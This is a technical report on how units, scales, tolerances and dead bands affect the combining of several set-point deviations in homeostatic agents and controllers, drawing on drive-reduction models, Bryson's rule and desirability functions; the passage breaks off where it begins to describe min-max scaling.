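# Units, scales and tolerance bands when an agent regulates several set-point variables

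## How units enter the combination of several deviations

Homeostatic regulation keeps several internal quantities near their target values at the same time. Mammals regulate core temperature, blood glucose and blood salt concentration. A mobile robot may regulate battery charge, motor temperature and the length of its job queue. Each target value is called a set point (about 37 °C for human core temperature), and the difference between the current value and the set point is the deviation. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* sets out one account from physiology, which posits a separate comparator for each regulated variable, such as a thermostat for temperature and a "glucostat" for glucose. Each comparator senses the deviation so that the body can respond. The article treats these comparators as metaphors.

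Differences in units don't matter when each comparator controls its own effector. A household thermostat switches a boiler and never has to compare degrees with anything else. Units become a problem when one agent regulates several variables but can do only one thing at a time. An animal that is both overheated and hungry can rest in the shade or walk into the sun to feed, and to choose, it has to compare some number of degrees with some amount of glucose. Formal models do this with an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the separate deviations into one number or one ranking. The number is called the drive, and the agent tries to reduce it. A weight is a multiplier that sets how much one variable contributes to the drive.

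### The drive function of Keramati and Gutkin

The best-known formula of this kind comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived the drive-reduction theory that the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 and joined it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. They treat the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension per regulated variable, and define drive as the distance of that point from the set point:

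$$D(H_t) = \Big( \sum_i |d_{i,t}|^n \Big)^{1/m}, \qquad d_{i,t} = h_{i,t} - h_i^*$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the value of variable $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^*$ is its set point and $d_{i,t}$ is its deviation. The formula raises the size of each deviation to the power $n$, adds the results and takes the $m$-th root. Setting $m = n = 1$ gives the sum of absolute deviations, and $m = n = 2$ gives Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The paper mistakenly states that $m = n = 1$ gives Euclidean distance. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) restates the function with the correct values.

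Reward is the fall in drive $D$ that an outcome causes. If the outcome shifts the body's state $H_t$ by $K_t$, its reward is $D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$, so food is rewarding when an animal is hungry and punishing when it is full. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which discounts the future and maximizes the sum of these rewards also minimizes the discounted sum of its drive over time. They conclude that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective.

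The paper's examples of $h_i$ are glucose level, body temperature and plasma osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood). The formula adds the three together and has no parameter for the scale of any of them. The paper names $m$, $n$ and the set points as things evolution might tune. The theorem does not set the scales either, because its proof works for any drive that is zero at the set point. It guarantees that the agent will minimize the drive in whatever units it is written, and an agent can do that perfectly while one of its variables contributes very little to the total.

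One can read each $h_i$ as a quantity that somebody has already rescaled sensibly. The omission makes no difference in the applications that made the model well known, because they have only one internal variable. The paper's simulations of temperature, energy and water each follow a single variable. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023), which tunes such agents to the salt-seeking of rats, uses a state space with one dimension, the sodium level. A change of unit then multiplies every drive by the same factor and preserves the order of the options, whereas with two variables it can reverse that order.

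### One patient, four answers

Suppose core temperature is 39 °C, with a set point of 37, and blood glucose is 3 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), with a set point of 5. The agent can do one of two things now: cool itself by 1 °C, or eat and raise its glucose by 1.5 mmol/L. Take drive to be the sum of squared deviations. (Leaving off the root makes no difference to a single choice, since the root of a smaller total is always smaller.)

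The starting drive is 2² + 2² = 8. Cooling brings the temperature deviation down to 1 and the drive to 5, a reduction of 3. Eating brings the glucose deviation down to 0.5 and the drive to 4.25, a larger reduction of 3.75, so the agent eats.

If the same body's temperature is measured in Fahrenheit, the deviation is 3.6 °F and cooling halves it, so cooling reduces the drive by 12.96 − 3.24 = 9.72. Eating still reduces it by 3.75, so the agent cools. If temperature stays in Celsius but glucose is reported in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), as American laboratories do, each 1 mmol/L becomes 18 mg/dL. The glucose deviation is then 36 and a meal shrinks it to 9, so eating reduces the drive by 1296 − 81 = 1215, compared with 3 for cooling.

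| Units | Drive removed by cooling | Drive removed by eating | Choice | Temperature's share of starting drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| °C and mmol/L | 3 | 3.75 | eat | 50% |
| °F and mmol/L | 9.72 | 3.75 | cool | 76% |
| °C and mg/dL | 3 | 1215 | eat | 0.3% |
| °F and mg/dL | 9.72 | 1215 | eat | 1% |

The patient is the same in every row. The bottom two rows are more worrying because the agent prefers one action by a wide margin. Cooling by one degree from a deviation of $d$ degrees reduces the drive by $2d - 1$, so with Celsius and mg/dL the agent would cool before eating only if its core temperature were more than 608 degrees above the set point. After one meal it would switch to cooling, since a second meal would overshoot. But if its glucose kept falling as fast as it ate, it would keep eating and leave the fever untreated, which is called neglect.

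Units also distort the size of the rewards an agent learns from. When $m$ is above 1 in Keramati and Gutkin's function, a large deviation in one variable reduces the reward for correcting another. They count this in the function's favour, since hunger suppresses other motives in animals, but the size of the reduction in the model depends on the units. Under Euclidean drive, cooling from 39 to 38 °C earns a reward of 1 when glucose is at its set point and 0.59 when glucose is 2 mmol/L short. If the same shortage is expressed as 36 mg/dL, the cooling earns only 0.04.

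### A change of unit is a change of weight

Suppose a new unit multiplies every reading of a deviation $d$ by a factor $k$. With absolute deviations, the variable's term changes from $|d|$ to $k|d|$, as if the designer had kept the old unit and given the variable a weight of $k$. With squared deviations, the term changes from $d^2$ to $k^2d^2$, a weight of $k^2$. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies temperature deviations by 1.8, which gives temperature a weight of 3.24 in a sum of squares. Switching from mmol/L to mg/dL gives glucose a weight of 324. If deviations are raised to the power $n$, the weight is $k^n$. Keramati and Gutkin set $n$ to 4 in one of their simulations, and with that exponent the switch to mg/dL would multiply the weight of glucose by 104,976.

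Leaving the weights out of a formula is therefore not neutral, because it sets each weight to 1 per unit and lets whoever picked the units decide how the variables trade off. In the example above, cooling overtakes eating once temperature has a weight above 1.25, and measuring temperature in a unit about a tenth smaller than the Celsius degree would have the same effect. For the same reason, a weight has no meaning without units, so the instruction "temperature counts double" is incomplete until the units of both deviations are given. In a weighted sum of absolute deviations, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate that sets how many degrees of fever count as much as a given shortfall of glucose.

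Reinforcement learning with several objectives has the same problem. It usually relies on scalarization, which combines several rewards into one, most simply by a weighted sum. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) describes choosing a scalarization as tricky for practitioners, because objectives often have different units or scales, and the weights that express a given preference change with them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a related result for matrix transformations of the rewards. If the weights applied to the transformed rewards are close enough to equal, scalarizing with these weights is equivalent to scalarizing the original rewards with a new set of weights. If they are too unequal, the new weights can fall outside the permitted range (non-negative and summing to one). A simple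 change of units avoids this difficulty because it multiplies each weight by a positive number, and dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to one again.

Some models multiply the whole drive by a constant, but this doesn't correct for the choice of units. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for example, reward is the change in drive times a constant $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the rewards for both cooling and eating, so the balance between them still depends on the units.

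### True zeros and arbitrary zeros

The conversions so far only multiply, but converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit also adds 32. Whether the added constant matters depends on a distinction in the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by the transformations that leave them intact. A ratio scale, used for mass, length and glucose concentration, has a true zero and permits only multiplication by a constant, as from inches to feet. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, has an arbitrary zero, so one may also add a constant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because 0 °C does not mark an absence of temperature.

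Using deviations removes half of this problem, the arbitrary zero. Stevens observed that dates are on an interval scale and periods of time are on a ratio scale, so one period can be double another but one date can't. A temperature's deviation from its set point is like a period of time, because subtracting the set point cancels the arbitrary zero. For example, 39 − 37 = 2 °C and 102.2 − 98.6 = 3.6 °F differ only by the factor 1.8, and a deviation that is twice another in Celsius is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. A method for fixing scales therefore only has to set one multiplier per variable.

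Forgetting this leads to two practical mistakes. The first is to convert a deviation with the full formula, which turns a 2 °C fever into a deviation of 35.6 °F. The second is to express every deviation as a percentage of its set point to remove the units. This works for glucose, where the shortage is 40% in either unit. For temperature, the percentage depends on where the zero lies, so the same fever is 5.4% in Celsius, 3.7% in Fahrenheit and 0.6% in kelvin. A percentage of the set point is unaffected by a change of unit only on a ratio scale, and even there a 40% deviation in one variable may not be as bad as a 40% deviation in another.

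Some quantities an agent might regulate are not even measured on an interval scale. If workload is rated from 1 to 7, there is no particular reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7 (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about ratings of agreement). Equal numerical differences between such ratings and a set point therefore need not represent equal deviations.

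The comparison across variables is still arbitrary. Whether eating reduces the drive more than cooling does depends on the scales used. The reference article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* says that science has little use for statements whose truth changes with the scale. An agent still has to act on such a statement unless someone sets the scales on other grounds.

### Four choices that designers run together

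Fixing the scales is one of four choices, and it is easy to make one of them while believing one has made another. A drive that keeps them apart looks like this:

$$D = \sum_i w_i \left( \frac{\max(0,\; |x_i - x_i^*| - b_i)}{s_i} \right)^n$$

The set point $x_i^*$ is the value the variable should have. The dead band is the range around the set point in which deviation carries no penalty, and $b_i$ is its half-width. The scale $s_i$ is the size of deviation that counts as one unit of badness; when a designer states it explicitly, it is a tolerance. The importance $w_i$ is how much a unit of badness in this variable counts relative to a unit of badness in another. If the thermometer changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit, $x_i^*$, $b_i$ and $s_i$ must change too, but $w_i$ must not. This gives a quick check on any set of parameters, because an importance that needs adjusting when the units change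 includes a scale.

The set point, dead band, importance and scale of temperature all affect the comparison between cooling and eating in the example. With Celsius, mmol/L and squared deviations, cooling was worth 3 and eating 3.75. Lowering the temperature set point by half a degree, to 36.5, raises the value of cooling to 4, so the agent cools instead of eating. Adding a dead band of half a degree on each side of the original set point reduces the value of cooling to 2. With neither of those changes, doubling the importance of temperature raises it to 6, and halving the temperature scale raises it to 12.

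The last two figures show why people confuse scale with importance. The drive depends on them only through $w_i / s_i^n$, so when $n = 2$, an observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether a variable had half the scale or four times the importance. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) merges the two. Its cost function for artificial agents gives each internal variable a preferred range and one coefficient that "scales the importance" of the variable, and a second coefficient weighs the total cost against the agent's task. If the sum includes an energy level in joules and an actuator temperature in degrees, each variable's coefficient has to both cancel its units and express its priority.

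Scales and weights should still be set separately, because different people know the answers. A physiologist or a motor manufacturer can say how large a temperature deviation does noticeable harm, but how much that harm matters beside a late delivery is for the robot's owner to decide. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards*, written for people who build indices out of many statistics, recommends first bringing all indicators onto a common scale, commonly by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range, and then selecting weights that suit the goals of the index, with expert opinion on relative importance where appropriate.

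A dead band can also be confused with a tolerance band. A tolerance band extends one tolerance on each side of the set point. Deviations inside it are small but still count, and at its edge the variable contributes one full unit. Inside a dead band the variable contributes nothing. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, give an example in which the width of the dead band does not set the scale. To keep a quantity between two limits, they penalize any shortfall below the lower limit and any excess above the upper one, with no penalty in between. The penalty grows by one for every raw unit of violation, however far apart the limits are. Widening the dead band for glucose therefore does not change how much each unit of violation counts once glucose leaves the band.

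Ávila Pires and colleagues also treat homeostatic regulation directly, in two versions that differ on these choices. One penalizes the overall distance from the set point without weights, as in the 2014 model. The other gives each variable a fixed weight and penalizes only shortfalls, on the reasoning that a sated agent would not actively make itself hungry again. In this report's terms, that is a dead band with no upper end. It suits stored energy better than blood glucose or core temperature, where an excess is also harmful. For such variables, a unit of excess may not do the same harm as a unit of shortfall, so a designer may need one scale above the set point and another below it.

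There are four main ways to choose the numbers $s_i$ or avoid needing them. First, the designer can state a tolerance for each variable, the deviation that counts as one unit of badness, and divide by it. Second, the scale can come from data, so that a deviation is judged relative to the variable's normal variation. This is close to Keramati and Gutkin's suggestion that drive measures how surprising a bodily state is. Third, the designer can look for an aggregation rule that ranks the options in the same order whatever the units, which removes the need for a common scale of badness. Fourth, the designer can calibrate the scales against something the variables share, such as their effect on survival or cost, or the trade-offs that a responsible person says they would accept.

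## The case for dividing each deviation by a stated tolerance

Control engineers usually handle mixed units by first asking the designer how large a deviation is acceptable in each variable. The agent then works with each deviation divided by that tolerance.

If a physician states tolerances of 0.5 °C and 1 mmol/L for the patient with a temperature of 39 °C and a glucose level of 3 mmol/L, the fever of 2 °C becomes a normalized deviation of 4, and the glucose shortage of 2 mmol/L becomes one of 2. The starting drive is 4² + 2² = 20. Cooling by 1 °C removes 16 − 4 = 12 from the drive, and eating removes 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, so the agent cools. It makes the same choice in any unit, because the tolerance converts along with the deviation. In Fahrenheit the fever is 3.6 degrees and the tolerance 0.9, and in mg/dL the shortage is 36 and the tolerance 18, so the ratios are still 4 and 2.

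Dividing by a stated tolerance lets people who understand each variable choose its scale, and it makes mistakes easier to spot. Anyone with medical training would object to a tolerance of 5 °C for core temperature, but the equivalent weight of 0.04 on the squared deviation would not stand out in a configuration file. A stated tolerance also stays fixed while the agent runs, unlike a scale computed from the variance of incoming data.

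### Scaling in process control

Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, a textbook on controlling systems with many inputs and outputs, make scaling the third of fourteen steps in designing a controller, well before the choice of a control method. They divide each variable by its largest expected or allowed change. For the control error, which is the deviation of an output from its target, this gives

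$$e = \frac{\hat e}{\hat e_{\max}}$$

where $\hat e$ is the error in its original unit and $\hat e_{\max}$ is the largest error the designer will allow. In their example of a heated room, the controller has to hold the temperature within 1 kelvin of its target, so a room that is half a kelvin too cold has a scaled error of 0.5.

The book also divides the inputs that the controller adjusts, such as heater power, by their largest allowed change, and disturbances, such as a fall in the outdoor temperature, by their largest expected change. For every system, the task is then to keep each error below 1, at least most of the time, using inputs below 1, as long as the disturbances stay below 1. When there are several outputs, scaled errors of the same size are about equally important. Skogestad and Postlethwaite warn that several of the book's later analyses depend critically on correct scaling.

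Their procedure uses the largest expected disturbance, which is a fact about the surroundings that an engineer can estimate from records, and the largest allowed error, which is a decision about performance. According to the book, scaling requires the engineer to make this decision at the start.

### Bryson's rule

The same idea appears in the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for controlling vehicles, robots and aircraft. An LQR controller minimizes a cost that adds up squared deviations and squared control effort over time:

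$$J = \int_0^\infty \Big( \sum_i Q_{ii}\, x_i^2 + \sum_j R_{jj}\, u_j^2 \Big)\, dt$$

Here $x_i$ is the deviation of variable $i$, $u_j$ is the size of control input $j$ (for example, a motor voltage or a steering angle), and $Q_{ii}$ and $R_{jj}$ are weights. Once someone has chosen the weights, a computer can work out the best controller. The textbook *Control System Design* calls this computation a problem in numerical analysis and says that the designer's real concern is selecting the weights.

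Bryson's rule sets each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value:

$$Q_{ii} = \frac{1}{(\text{maximum acceptable } x_i)^2}, \qquad R_{jj} = \frac{1}{(\text{maximum acceptable } u_j)^2}$$

Under Bryson's rule, each term in the cost equals 1 when its variable is at its largest acceptable value. When deviations are squared, this is the same as dividing each one by its tolerance. The example above follows the rule, with weights of 4 per square degree and 1 per square mmol/L. Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, says the rule is especially important when the units make the variables numerically very different. The rule is still in everyday use. For example, *Modeling and Simulation of an Active Car Suspension* (2025) uses it to calculate all the weights for a controller that smooths a car's ride.

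Designers who skip this step can end up comparing weights that have different units. *Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes a controller that steers a car to damp its trailer's sway. Lane position has a weight of 25 and steering a weight of 100, which the paper says is the largest weight in order to keep steering demand small. But the first weight is per unit of distance squared and the second is per unit of angle squared. If the steering angle is in radians, the same controller written in degrees would have a steering weight of about 0.03, far below 25, and would steer exactly as before. The controller may work well, but the order of its weights doesn't show that it keeps steering demand small. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises giving larger weights to the variables that are most important to regulate, but this advice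 only makes sense once the deviations have a common scale.

A tolerance doesn't determine how important a variable is, though. *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis* (2026) applies Bryson's rule to four variables for a two-wheeled balancing robot, then multiplies the resulting weights by 10, 5, 50 and 0.1 to give some variables priority. The factor of 50 applies to an angle with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Cutting that tolerance to 1.4 degrees would have the same effect, but writing the factor separately keeps the choice of priority distinct from the choice of tolerance. The paper converts the 10 degrees to radians and correctly leaves the factor of 50 unchanged.

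Hespanha says that Bryson's rule usually gives good results but is often only the starting point for trial and error. One reason is that, as *Control System Design* acknowledges, a quadratic cost is rarely the true design objective. Mirkin, in *Control Theory*, says that no performance index can reflect every requirement, so optimization should be a design tool and not the goal. An engineer can simulate the controller, see that the car drifts too far from its lane, and change a weight. Part of the rule's success therefore comes from people checking the results. An agent that keeps minimizing its drive with the original tolerances lacks that protection if nobody checks what it does.

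### What a wrong tolerance does

Suppose the physician states a fever tolerance of 1 °C instead of 0.5 °C. The fever's normalized deviation falls from 4 to 2, and cooling now reduces the drive by 2² − 1² = 3, a quarter of the previous reduction. Eating still reduces it by 3.75, so the agent now eats instead of cooling.

This holds in general for squared penalties. If the right tolerance is $s$ and the designer states $ks$, the penalty for a deviation $d$ becomes

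$$\left(\frac{d}{ks}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^2$$

Overstating a tolerance by a factor of $k$ therefore divides the penalty by $k^2$, and understating it by the same factor multiplies the penalty by $k^2$. A change of unit scales the penalty in the same way, but an error in the tolerance comes from a person's judgement, and no conversion will reveal it.

Rough tolerances are often good enough. In the example, cooling beats eating for any temperature tolerance below about 0.89 °C, so a physician whose true tolerance was 0.5 °C could overstate it by more than 75% without changing the agent's choice. But with a tenfold error, which makes the tolerance 5 °C, lowering the fever by one degree would reduce the drive by only 0.12. That is slightly less than the reduction from correcting a glucose shortage of 0.35 mmol/L, about a third of that variable's tolerance.

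Only the ratio between the tolerances affects this choice. If the physician doubles both, cooling removes 3 from the cost and eating removes about 0.94, so the agent still cools. But when the cost also includes effort, as it does in LQR, doubling every deviation tolerance makes the agent act less.

### Desirability functions

Industrial statisticians arrived at a similar method for a different job, choosing the settings of a manufacturing process when the product has several measurable qualities. In 1965 E. C. Harrington proposed turning each measurement into a desirability, a score from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (ideal), and combining the scores by their geometric mean. As Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, notes, Harrington used exponential functions for the scores. For a variable with an ideal value midway between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$, his function is

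$$d = \exp\left(-|z|^n\right), \qquad z = \frac{2Y - (U + L)}{U - L}$$

where $Y$ is the measured value and the designer chooses $n$. The quantity $z$ is the deviation from the midpoint divided by half the distance between the limits. In other words, it is a normalized deviation whose tolerance is the half-width of the band. The score is 1 at the midpoint and about 0.37 at either limit. When $n = 2$ for every variable, the geometric mean of the scores is highest where the sum of the squared normalized deviations is lowest, so Harrington's method ranks the options exactly as Bryson's rule would.

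In 1980 George Derringer and Ronald Suich replaced the exponentials with functions that reach 0 at the limits and put the target $T$ anywhere between them. NIST's *Multiple responses*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives their formula for a variable with a target value, which is equivalent to

$$d(Y) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{Y - L}{T - L}\right)^{s} & L \le Y \le T \\[2ex] \left(\dfrac{U - Y}{U - T}\right)^{t} & T \le Y \le U \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

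For a quality that should be as high as possible, the score follows the first line up to $T$ and stays at 1 above it. For one that should be as low as possible, it is 1 below $T$ and falls to 0 at $U$. The exponents $s$ and $t$ set how quickly the score drops away from the target: with an exponent above 1 it drops quickly at first, and with one below 1 it stays high until close to the limit. (NIST's page swaps the words "convex" and "concave" when describing these curves.) The overall desirability of $k$ variables is

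$$D = (d_1 d_2 \cdots d_k)^{1/k}$$

Each score is one difference divided by another, so the units and any arbitrary zero cancel. One can enter temperatures in Fahrenheit directly, without subtracting the set point first.

NIST illustrates the method with Derringer and Suich's data on a compound for tyre treads. The tread should resist abrasion and have a high modulus (a measure of stiffness). Its elongation at break should be between 400 and 600, with a target of 500, and its hardness between 60 and 75, with a target of 67.5. One of the twenty test runs had the best abrasion resistance and the highest modulus, but its elongation was only 240, so its overall desirability is 0. The recommended recipe is more moderate. It scores 0.34 for abrasion, 1 for modulus, roughly 0.5 for elongation and 0.76 for hardness, and its overall desirability is 0.596.

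Derringer and Suich's limits must mark the point at which a value becomes wholly unacceptable, and confusing them with tolerances can change the agent's choice. If the patient's limits were one tolerance from the set point, at 36.5 and 37.5 °C and at 4 and 6 mmol/L, both values would already be outside them and every option would score 0. Suppose instead that the limits are 41 °C and 2.5 mmol/L, with exponents of 1. The temperature then scores 0.5 and the glucose 0.2. Cooling raises the temperature score to 0.75 and the overall desirability from 0.32 to 0.39. Eating raises the glucose score to 0.8 and the overall desirability to 0.63, so this agent eats, whereas the one using tolerances of 0.5 °C and 1 mmol/L cools. Neither choice depends on the units. The agents choose differently because the fever is halfway to its limit while the glucose is four-fifths of the way, and because a geometric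 mean strongly favours raising the lowest score.

### A unit of badness, a dead band and a hard limit

A designer who writes "37 ± 0.5 °C" may intend the half degree as a unit for measuring how bad a deviation is, as the edge of a dead band, or as a hard limit that rules out any action taking the temperature outside that range. An agent will behave differently in each case.

The table compares the three uses for a single agent. Its glucose penalty is always the squared deviation from 5 mmol/L, with a tolerance of 1 mmol/L. For the dead band, the temperature penalty is the squared distance beyond the band's edge, in units of 0.5 °C.

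| Situation | Unit of badness | Dead band | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 °C, glucose on target; the agent can cool by 0.4 °C | cools (removes 0.64) | gains nothing by cooling | gains nothing by cooling |
| 37.4 °C, 3 mmol/L; a meal adds 1.5 mmol/L but means 0.2 °C of warming in the sun | eats (−3.75 for glucose, +0.8 for temperature) | eats (−3.75 for glucose, +0.04 for temperature) | stays in the shade, hungry |
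| 39 °C, 3 mmol/L; the agent can cool by 1 °C or eat 1.5 mmol/L | cools (12 against 3.75) | cools (8 against 3.75) | has no preference, as both outcomes break the limit |

A unit of badness suits a variable that is best at its set point. A dead band suits a variable whose small deviations do no harm or aren't worth the effort of correcting. A hard limit suits dangers that no amount of glucose could make up for, but the last row shows that an agent outside the limit has no reason to prefer 38 °C to 39 °C.

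Despite its name, the "maximum acceptable value" in Bryson's rule is only a unit for penalizing deviations, not a hard limit. A variable at twice its maximum acceptable value adds 4 to the penalty at that moment, and the controller will leave it there if correcting it would add a larger penalty elsewhere. Guaranteeing that the variable stays inside the band requires a separate constraint.

Software for desirability functions offers several of these uses, sometimes in one menu. Stat-Ease's *Desirability Details* describes a "range" goal, which scores 1 between two limits and 0 outside them, and a "target" goal, whose score falls gradually from the target to 0 at the limits, combining a unit of badness with a hard limit. Developers have also had to address the lack of guidance outside the limits, where every option scores 0. Kuhn's software lets users replace a score of 0 with a small positive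 number, since with many variables it may be hard to find any option that is acceptable on all of them. JMP's *Construction of Desirability Functions* uses smooth curves that stop short of 0 and 1, because the Derringer–Suich functions have corners that don't always suit its optimization algorithm.

SigmaXL's *Multiple Response Optimization* suggests a riskier remedy, which is to relax the requirements and rerun the optimization if the overall desirability is 0, and to tighten them or increase the weights if it is 1. This is reasonable if the original limits were guesses. But if a limit marked a real danger, the user has redefined what is acceptable in order to get an answer. Multiplying by separate priority factors, as the designers of the balancing robot did, leaves the stated tolerances unchanged.

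### Bands with unequal sides

Blood glucose shows why a variable may need a different scale on each side of its set point. A fall in glucose can cause confusion and loss of consciousness within minutes or hours, whereas a rise of similar size after a meal is normal. Diabetes guidelines commonly recommend keeping glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L, so for a set point of 5 mmol/L the tolerance is about 1 mmol/L below and 5 mmol/L above.

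When a variable can deviate further in one direction than the other, Skogestad and Postlethwaite scale for the worst case. They use the smaller allowed deviation for an error or an input, and the larger expected deviation for a disturbance. For example, an input that can range from 0 to 10 and normally sits at 4 has a scale of 4. They acknowledge that this may be too conservative when several variables are asymmetric.

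For an agent that has to choose between variables, it isn't even reliably conservative. With a single glucose tolerance of 1 mmol/L, a reading of 8 after lunch has a penalty of 3² = 9, the same as a fever of 38.5 °C with a temperature tolerance of 0.5 °C. The agent may work on bringing down a harmless peak while a slightly smaller fever goes untreated. Being strict about one variable means being lax about the others, because they all compete for the same actions. The remedy is to state a tolerance for each side:

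$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} (d/s^-)^2 & d < 0 \\ (d/s^+)^2 & d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the current value minus the set point. With $s^-$ = 1 and $s^+$ = 5 mmol/L, the reading of 8 has a penalty of only 0.36, and a reading of 3 still has a penalty of 4. Derringer and Suich's functions have this flexibility already, since the target need not be in the middle and each side has its own exponent.

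### Where the numbers come from

For bodily variables, the obvious source of a tolerance is the clinical reference range, which laboratories usually define as the middle 95% of values in healthy people. For buildings, the thermal comfort standard ISO 7730 uses the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants, which one of its categories requires to be below 10%. Manufacturers publish operating limits for motors and batteries. For a variable such as job queue length, there may be no published figure, so the designer has to ask the people who run the operation. Physics occasionally supplies a common scale. *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026) bases its default weights on the mechanical energy in each variable, so the user has less to tune by hand.

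Designers of artificial agents often choose the numbers themselves. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents test environments for AI agents. In one of them, an agent moves around a small grid and has to keep the food and water in its body at suitable levels. It receives a negative score when a level falls below a lower threshold or rises above an upper one, so each variable has a dead band. Deficiency and excess are scored separately, so each side of the band could have a different scale. Pihlakas argues that many safety objectives should be soft constraints, which an agent can trade off up to a point but whose weight rises steeply as deviations grow. Others should be hard constraints when they compete with performance, though agents would still balance them against one another.

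In the sister benchmark *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), language models regulate two variables, each with a target of 100, by choosing how much to add at every step while random changes push the levels up and down. Each variable has a dead band within 10 units of the target, where there is no penalty. Outside it, the penalty is 10 times the full deviation, so it jumps from 0 at a deviation of 10 to 110 at a deviation of 11. Levels of 100 and 109 are therefore treated alike, but a rise from 109 to 111 brings a penalty of 110. Because the two variables have the same target and the same form of penalty, the problem of mixed units does not arise.

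These benchmarks provide little evidence about whether a given tolerance is right. Even sensible tolerances can't make an agent balance its variables if it isn't minimizing the penalties. In Pihlakas's food-and-water environment, a simple program of handwritten rules averaged 16, while an agent acting at random averaged −182 and agents trained with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms averaged between −182 and −185 when the layout changed between episodes. But the trained agents also did no better than random when they had only food to regulate, so the relative scale of the variables can't have been the problem. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests, two small language models from 2024 both regulated one variable well, but with two variables they sometimes drove one far past its target. GPT-4o mini ended one run with one variable 3 units above its target and the other 10,978 units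 above. The model received the rewards for each variable separately and on the same scale, so mis-scaled rewards don't explain the failure.

### Does a tolerance confuse what is normal with what matters?

The main objection to stated tolerances is that a penalty should reflect harm, but the most convenient numbers describe what is common. A clinical reference range, by definition, excludes 5% of healthy people. It may also be wide because people differ from one another, even if each person's own level hardly changes. In that case, a deviation well inside the range could be a serious change for a particular patient. Similarly, if a motor routinely runs between 40 and 80 °C, the designer can't infer from that range how much damage another 10 degrees would do.

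The engineers' procedure avoids this objection because it scales errors by the deviation that is *allowed*. Skogestad and Postlethwaite use expected changes to scale disturbances. They also mention scaling outputs by their expected variation, but only for deciding which outputs to control. The comfort standard avoids the objection too, because its limits are based on how many people would be dissatisfied. The objection therefore applies to using a reference range as a tolerance without further thought, but not to tolerances based on harm.

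Even when everyone thinks about harm, two experts asked "how large a deviation is acceptable?" can have different levels of harm in mind. Suppose a robot's motor starts to wear noticeably at 10 °C above its set point and fails at 30 °C above it. If the manufacturer gives 30 °C as the acceptable maximum, while the warehouse manager gives the queue length at which customers first complain, then one unit of badness means a ruined motor for one variable and a few annoyed customers for the other. Compared with a tolerance based on noticeable wear, the motor's tolerance is three times too large, so its squared penalty is nine times too small. The designer can ask both experts about the same level of harm, such as the smallest deviation that would make them step in, or keep the manufacturer's figure and give the motor an importance of 9 to compensate. Stepping in may still matter more for a motor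 than for a queue, and to settle that, someone has to compare the two directly, for instance by asking the robot's owner for weights.

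## The case for taking scales from observed variation

A designer can measure how much each variable normally varies and divide its deviations by that amount, instead of asking experts what they would accept. Two engineers who start from the same log files will get the same scales, and nobody has to agree on what "acceptable" means. A variable's normal variation may also already reflect how much its deviations matter. Mammals, for example, keep core temperature within a narrow range because large swings are dangerous.

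### Three ways to turn data into a scale

The most familiar method is the z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the observed values and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean. An agent with a set point can subtract the set point instead of $\mu$ and take only $\sigma$ from the data.

*Homeostatic dysregulation proceeds in parallel in multiple physiological systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2015) lists the means and standard deviations of 37 blood markers in four large health studies. In a study of older women, sodium has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 2.9, and potassium has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A woman with readings of 146 and 5.2 is 6 units above the mean for sodium and 1 unit above it for potassium. Dividing by the standard deviations cancels the units, as dividing by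 a stated tolerance does, and gives z-scores of 2.1 and 2.3. Her potassium reading is therefore slightly more unusual, even though the raw squared deviation for sodium is 36 times as large.

Standardizing also cancels any weight that the designer applied beforehand. If the designer multiplies a penalty by 10 to give it priority, its standard deviation also grows tenfold, so dividing by that standard deviation removes the extra weight. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids this by dividing all the components of a robot's learning signal by one common scale, which preserves the ratios between them. With separate scales, the designer has to apply the weights after dividing.

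Min-max scaling uses the range of attainable values instead of their typical spread. For a penalty $f_i$, it is

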